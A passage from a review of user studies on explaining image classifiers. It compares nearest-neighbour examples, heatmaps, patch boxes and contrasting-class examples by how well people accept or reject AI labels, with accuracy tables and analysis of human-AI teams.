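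Participants rated the AI from 0 to 100. Their average rating was 60.1 when the examples kept the person's distance from the tracks and 48.5 when they varied it. This is sensible because distance affects the danger. Ratings did not differ significantly between examples with the same background (55.0 on average) and examples with varied backgrounds (53.6), although the background was irrelevant and keeping it the same should have lowered the rating. Only five of the 59 participants clearly preferred varied backgrounds. An instruction video had warned all participants that overly similar examples might mean the AI would fail on other images.

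The experiment had no heatmap group, so it can't show that heatmaps would have done better. It also had novices rate an invented AI rather than make decisions about labels. Still, it suggests that people consider whether the examples seem relevant to the question and overlook what the examples imply about the classifier. That weakens the case for using examples to find a classifier's recurring faults, even if they help people check individual labels.

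### The case for heatmaps

A developer who wants to know whether a classifier relies on the sky may find a heatmap more useful than three pictures of parachutes. The accept/reject task doesn't measure this benefit.

That defence is plausible, but it needs separate evidence. Nguyen and colleagues point to earlier work in which heatmaps helped locate tumours in X-rays and teach people to distinguish butterflies. They also cite an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues on debugging, in which people relied heavily on predicted labels rather than heatmaps.

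The 2021 study also tested only two heatmap methods, on a single classifier. The researchers had tried three more in a pilot study, including the widely used Integrated Gradients and SHAP, but dropped them because their maps were too noisy to be useful. This selection therefore probably favored the heatmaps available in 2021, but the results provide little evidence about later designs.

In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) distinguish heatmaps that explain "why husky?" from those that explain "why husky and not shih-tzu?". The first kind may cover the whole dog, while the second should highlight the features that distinguish the two breeds. GradCAM, as normally used, produces only the first kind. The researchers propose testing the second kind by blacking out the pixels the map marks as most important, in steps, and tracking the gap between the two breeds' probabilities.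 The second kind might have helped with the bee eater, where highlighting the whole bird was no use. However, the proposed scores measure whether a map reflects the classifier's behaviour, and the 2021 results are a good reason to test such maps on people as well.

Other studies change what the user sees. *SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) turns a heatmap and a set of named concepts into a simple line drawing, such as one showing the raised brows and dropped jaw behind the label "surprised". In its user studies, people interpreted the sketches more quickly than ordinary heatmaps. The drawing process goes beyond the original classifier's calculations, so a sketch may be easy to read without accurately showing how the classifier made its decision. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) combines example images with heatmaps,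 using the features that contributed to a decision to help select the neighbours. The 2021 paper had suggested exploring such a combination.

### What users like and how well they decide

In *Position*, Dodge (2022) makes the most direct published attack on examples, which he calls case-based explanations. He advises against using them unless the classifier is kNN or something similar, arguing in part that users dislike them. In two experiments with written explanations of decisions about people, such as loans or the risk of reoffending, participants rated examples worst or nearly worst of four styles. One participant objected that the AI had compared a defendant with "only 22 other identical individuals", of whom little more than half had reoffended.

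Dodge also argues that examples are weak evidence for a strong claim and can contradict the decision they are meant to support, as they did for 16% of the test cases in one of his earlier experiments. Closeness in a classifier's feature space may also mean little if the features leave out something important, and some training data is too private to show. His objection about unsuitable classifiers applies to the post-hoc neighbours of 2021 but much less to the 2022 classifiers.

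Other users have been fairly positive about examples. In *Cases are King*, Gates, Leake and Wilkerson asked 89 people to rate explanations of whether a drinker was over the legal driving limit. Participants responded well to seeing the most similar past drinker, and none of the four versions tested was rated negatively overall. The stakes and subject probably explain some of the difference, since being compared with strangers is more objectionable when the decision is about someone's liberty.

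These ratings do not show whether people decide more accurately. Participants in HIVE said they would switch from a model with explanations to one without only if the second was 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate, depending on the stakes, even though the explanations had often failed to help them spot errors. The stronger evidence in Dodge's paper is therefore an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues that measured behaviour. Examples did not improve performance, and they seemed to lead people to follow advice even when it was wrong, much as nearest neighbours did with the dog images.

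Users may even rate the less useful display higher. In the drink-driving study, scores for trust and convincingness fell when Gates and colleagues added the most similar drinker with the opposite result. An opposing example could help a user notice a mistake, but the study did not measure whether it did.

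## Experiments on marking matching patches and choosing which examples to show

In the 2021 dog experiment, example pictures led people to accept wrong labels as well as right ones. Nguyen's group then tested whether people would catch more errors if the display marked the matching patches, let users choose the patches, or included pictures from other likely categories.

### The 2022 user study

Nguyen and colleagues recruited lay users online and gave each 30 accept/reject questions about either ImageNet pictures or CUB birds. Half of the AI's labels were wrong. Users had to answer every question correctly in a short screening test before taking part. The researchers analysed 709 submissions, about 60 for each of the six conditions on each image collection.

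All participants saw the label and a confidence score. One group, whose AI was ResNet-50, received no explanation. The kNN group saw up to five neighbours from the predicted category. Two groups saw the top-ranked pictures from EMD-Corr or CHM-Corr with boxes around the matching patches, and another two saw the same pictures without boxes.

Before every question, all users, including the group given no explanation, saw labelled pictures of the predicted category, three for an ImageNet object and six for a bird. The study therefore measured what people gain from further pictures that resemble the input.

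| What users saw | ImageNet accuracy (%) | CUB accuracy (%) | CUB: wrong labels rejected (%) | CUB: right labels accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation (ResNet-50) | 81.56 | 65.50 | 41.22 | 89.87 |
| kNN | 75.76 | 64.75 | 33.22 | 96.28 |
| EMD-Corr, no boxes | 77.72 | 64.12 | 35.36 | 92.88 |
| EMD-Corr, boxes | 78.87 | 67.64 | 50.34 | 84.94 |
| CHM-Corr, no boxes | 77.56 | 65.72 | 38.78 | 92.66 |
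| CHM-Corr, boxes | 77.23 | 69.72 | 53.45 | 85.99 |

The paper gives some of the rates in the last two columns, and the rest follow from its figures for overall accuracy and rejections.

On ImageNet, users who saw no explanation did best. EMD-Corr users did significantly better than kNN users, but the boxes made no significant difference for either classifier. In one case, ResNet-50 and EMD-Corr both labelled a tow truck "cab". All the users who saw no explanation rejected the label, while half of those who saw EMD-Corr's pictures accepted it.

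The no-explanation group's lead is hard to interpret because each classifier's users saw different images with different mistakes. ResNet-50's errors may have been easier to spot. The comparison between boxes and no boxes is much easier to interpret, since both groups judged the same classifier's labels with the same example pictures.

On birds, the boxes raised accuracy by 4.00 points for CHM-Corr and 3.52 for EMD-Corr, and both groups with boxes did significantly better than every group without them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that re-ranking by patches brings in more varied pictures, which may contain more evidence against a wrong label, and that boxes on background or uninformative patches may make users doubt the AI. The boxes appear to be the main cause, since the table shows that users rejected 33% of wrong labels with kNN, 39% with CHM-Corr's pictures alone and 53% with the boxes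 visible.

### Better judgement or more doubt?

CHM-Corr's boxes also made people reject twice as many right labels, 14% instead of 7%. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they give one of the answers. Its measure of discrimination is

d′ = z(share of wrong labels rejected) − z(share of right labels rejected),

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. Someone who guesses has a d′ of zero. Nguyen and colleagues do not calculate it, but their group averages give 1.17 for CHM-Corr both with and without boxes. For EMD-Corr it is 1.04 with boxes and 1.09 without.

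Group averages hide differences between users, so these values are rough. They suggest that the boxes made people more likely to reject any label, right or wrong, but no better at telling which were wrong. Rejecting more labels can by itself raise scores in a test where half the labels are wrong and most people accept too many. The boxes also did little to help users distinguish one of the most confusing pairs of species. Twenty users with CHM-Corr's boxes accepted "loggerhead shrike" for a great grey shrike, compared with 19 without boxes.

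### What happens at realistic error rates

Real classifiers are wrong on far fewer than half of the CUB test pictures. CHM-Corr gets 83.27% right and ResNet-50 gets 85.83%. The paper does not work out how its users would do at those rates, but the sum is simple if people keep rejecting right and wrong labels as often as they did in the experiment:

CHM-Corr with boxes: 0.8327 × 85.99 + 0.1673 × 53.45 ≈ 80.5%

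No explanation: 0.8583 × 89.87 + 0.1417 × 41.22 ≈ 83.0%

The order reverses, and both groups would do worse than someone who accepted every label. The cleaner comparison gives a similar result, since CHM-Corr users without boxes would score about 83.6%, three percentage points more than users with them. The kNN users accepted wrong labels most often, but they would score about 87.1% because they also accepted nearly all the right ones.

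These estimates assume that people's behaviour stays the same, but it could change. People who notice that an AI is usually right may reject fewer of its labels, and the boxes might then do less harm.

Overall accuracy also weights both kinds of mistake equally. At CHM-Corr's real error rate, the boxes would help users catch about 2.5 more wrong labels per 100 bird photographs, but would also lead them to reject about 5.6 more correct ones. The boxes are therefore worth using if missing an error is more than about 2.3 times as harmful as a needless rejection. Missing a tumour would easily meet that condition, but the study did not test tumour detection.

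The boxes may also help if people see only images the classifier is unsure about. If both kinds of user error count equally, the boxes start to help when about 31% of the labels are wrong. CHM-Corr's winning species gets fewer than half of the 20 votes on 19% of the CUB photographs, and about 53% of those labels are wrong. On trials of this kind, users scored 62.92% with boxes and 51.94% without. Wrong labels were more common in those trials than they would be in practice, which exaggerates the gain.

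### Dividing the work between people and the AI

Sending doubtful images to people is the idea behind the paper's human-AI team. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the confidence threshold for leaving an image to the AI was 45%. The AI handled 88.5% of the images and was right on 89.15% of them, while people were right on 84.62% of the others:

0.885 × 89.15 + 0.115 × 84.62 = 88.63%.

The AI alone scored 86.11%, higher than its labelling accuracy of 83.14% on corrected ImageNet labels, because the score also counts cases where the AI had low confidence in a wrong label and rejected it. The team score counts a person's correct rejections as successes too, even though those images are left without a correct label. Since people could only accept or reject ResNet-50's label, the team could never label more than 83.14% of the images correctly.

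| Classifier | ImageNet: AI alone (%) | ImageNet: team (%) | CUB: AI alone (%) | CUB: team (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.11 | 88.63 | 87.38 | 87.45 |
| kNN | 85.95 | 87.24 | 87.40 | 86.66 |
| EMD-Corr | 85.91 | 88.02 | 86.88 | 86.86 |
| CHM-Corr | 85.36 | 87.89 | 85.48 | 86.25 |

Teams beat the AI alone by an average of 2.11 points on ImageNet and 0.02 on CUB. Two of the four CUB teams scored lower than their AI, although Nguyen and colleagues write that teams beat it "consistently". The best team on both datasets used ResNet-50 and no explanations, so the study supports dividing work by confidence but gives little evidence that the explanations caused the gain.

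The researchers simulated these teams by combining the AI's answers with people's answers from the user study, where wrong labels were far more common than in ordinary use. Of the 455 ImageNet trials below ResNet-50's threshold, 408 (90%) had wrong labels, compared with about 63% of labels below the threshold in the full collection. The team's gain on ImageNet probably holds despite this difference, although its size is uncertain. After reweighting to the natural mix of right and wrong labels, the team would still beat the AI if people had accepted as few as six of the 47 right labels in those trials.

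### How unusual is complementary performance?

It is uncommon for a person and an AI working together to do better than either would alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

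People and AI together did better than the better of the two alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were more skilled than the AI, and worse by 0.54 when the AI was more skilled. In one experiment on bird pictures, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When the same researchers used fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. This would fit the 2022 results, where teams gained on everyday objects but hardly at all on birds that most users could not name.

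In more than 95% of the reviewed systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and the AI in advance, and their average gain was small and not statistically significant. The 2022 teams divided up images instead of parts of a task, but they used the same neglected type of design.

Fok and Weld also concluded that explanations rarely produce complementary performance, and argued that an explanation helps only if it lets people verify the AI's answer. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) dispute that requirement in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They prove that an explanation computed from the input and the AI's prediction adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has both, so any benefit to real people must come from helping them use information they would otherwise miss. This ideal decision-maker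 knows how every feature relates to the right answer, which for CUB would mean knowing what all 200 species look like. Most users do not know this, so a picture of the right bird can still teach them something.

Guo and colleagues recommend first measuring how well people do without explanations and how much room that leaves for improvement. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, where people did badly unaided, similar examples raised accuracy by 8 points and heatmaps over the words raised it by 10. Heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlapped. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from having anything extra to look at. The bird studies cannot rule this out without also showing people meaningless boxes.

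### Letting users choose the patches

CHM-Corr sometimes compares background or other parts of the image that mean little to a person. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) built an interface called CHM-Corr++ that lets users correct this. The user selects cells on a 7 by 7 grid, and the classifier compares only those patches and gives a new label with new examples. In one case, CHM-Corr labeled a cardinal a summer tanager when it used only patches from the body, but changed the label to "cardinal" when the user added the beak.

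Eighteen people, mostly graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions about whether CHM-Corr's original label was right. Their accuracy averaged 73.57% with the interactive version and 72.68% with ordinary boxes, a difference that was not statistically significant. They rejected about 60% of wrong labels with both versions. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

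The interface could mislead people. When CHM-Corr was wrong and kept its label after the user changed the patches, participants judged the label correctly only 52.55% of the time, compared with 65.43% when it switched to the right species. Users seem to have treated a stable answer as a sign that it was correct, but a classifier can make the same mistake from several sets of patches. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that most CUB birds are large and centred, so users had little to gain from redirecting the classifier. Images of cluttered scenes would be a fairer test of the interface.

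### Showing other likely answers

PCNN's pictures of other likely species let the user compare the possible species. Five pictures of Caspian terns may all look convincing, but less so beside a picture of an elegant tern that matches the input better.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this on 60 lay volunteers from their own institution. Thirty-three saw five examples of the AI's top species, and 27 saw five PCNN examples. There was no group without examples, so the experiment compares two ways of choosing them but does not show whether either is better than none.

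| | Top species only | PCNN |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy (%) | 54.55 | 64.58 |
| Wrong labels rejected (%) | 22.28 | 49.31 |
| Right labels accepted (%) | 90.99 | 79.78 |

Part of the ten-point gain is due to chance in sampling. The group that saw only the top species happened to get more wrong labels (525 of 990), which its members judged least accurately. With an even split in both groups, the gap would be about 7.9 points. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues also report a gain on dog breeds, from 63.55% to 69.21%, in *Probable-class Nearest-neighbor Explanations Improve AI & Human Accuracy*, the slides for a 2025 conference talk.

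PCNN users, like those who saw boxes in 2022, caught more errors but also rejected more right labels. The classifier in this study is right on 88.59% of CUB pictures. At that rate, by the same arithmetic as before, PCNN users would score about 76.3% and the other group 83.2%. PCNN would be the better choice only if more than about 29% of the labels were wrong, or if missed errors were especially harmful. Unlike with the boxes, however, d′ rises from 0.58 to 0.82, so PCNN users seem to have become somewhat better at telling right labels from wrong ones, as well as more suspicious. A plausible reason is that a picture of the true species gives them something specific to compare.

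### Showing more typical examples

Courtney Ford and Mark Keane kept to the predicted category but chose different pictures from it. Their method, in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, builds an average-looking image of each category from the median value at every pixel, then favours training pictures that stay close to this image in the regions most important for recognising the category. The ranking formula does not include the new picture, so users see something close to textbook examples. If the AI has mislabelled an odd-looking picture, these examples should make the mismatch obvious, whereas the picture's nearest neighbours are likely to be odd in the same way.

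Ford and Keane tested this with 98 people who judged labels for handwritten digits in Kannada, a south Indian script. Each person saw 36 digits, half of them wrongly labelled, with three examples for each digit. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who saw typical examples rated wrong labels as less correct (2.49) than people who saw nearest neighbours did (2.83). The two groups rated right labels almost the same (4.33 and 4.35). Overall, the group that saw typical examples judged more labels correctly (70% against 65%) and took about 13 seconds per digit instead of 16.

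This is the only one of these experiments in which people caught more errors without noticeably doubting right answers. But the setting was favourable because the digits were clean and centred, and one typical "4" can represent its category fairly well. A bird species may need several typical pictures, for males and females or for birds perched and in flight. The study also lacked a group that saw no examples. Participants did not find the typical examples more helpful or trust the system more, so user ratings alone would not have shown the improvement.

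### Contrasting evidence for language models

In the 2025 slides, Nguyen and colleagues propose extending PCNN's idea to language models. A model would show users contrasting evidence behind its answer, in text and images. The model could also use such evidence itself by answering first, then comparing that answer with evidence for and against it.

An earlier experiment on text by Bansal and colleagues is relevant to the first proposal. An AI judged whether product reviews were positive or negative, and some participants saw explanations for both possible answers. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment and estimate that this left people's accuracy unchanged on book reviews and lowered it by about 2 points on beer reviews. The explanations contained almost nothing useful that people had not already taken from the review. Contrasting evidence can help more when users cannot judge the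 answer unaided, as with the terns, but a language model would then have to find evidence as reliable as a correctly labelled photograph.
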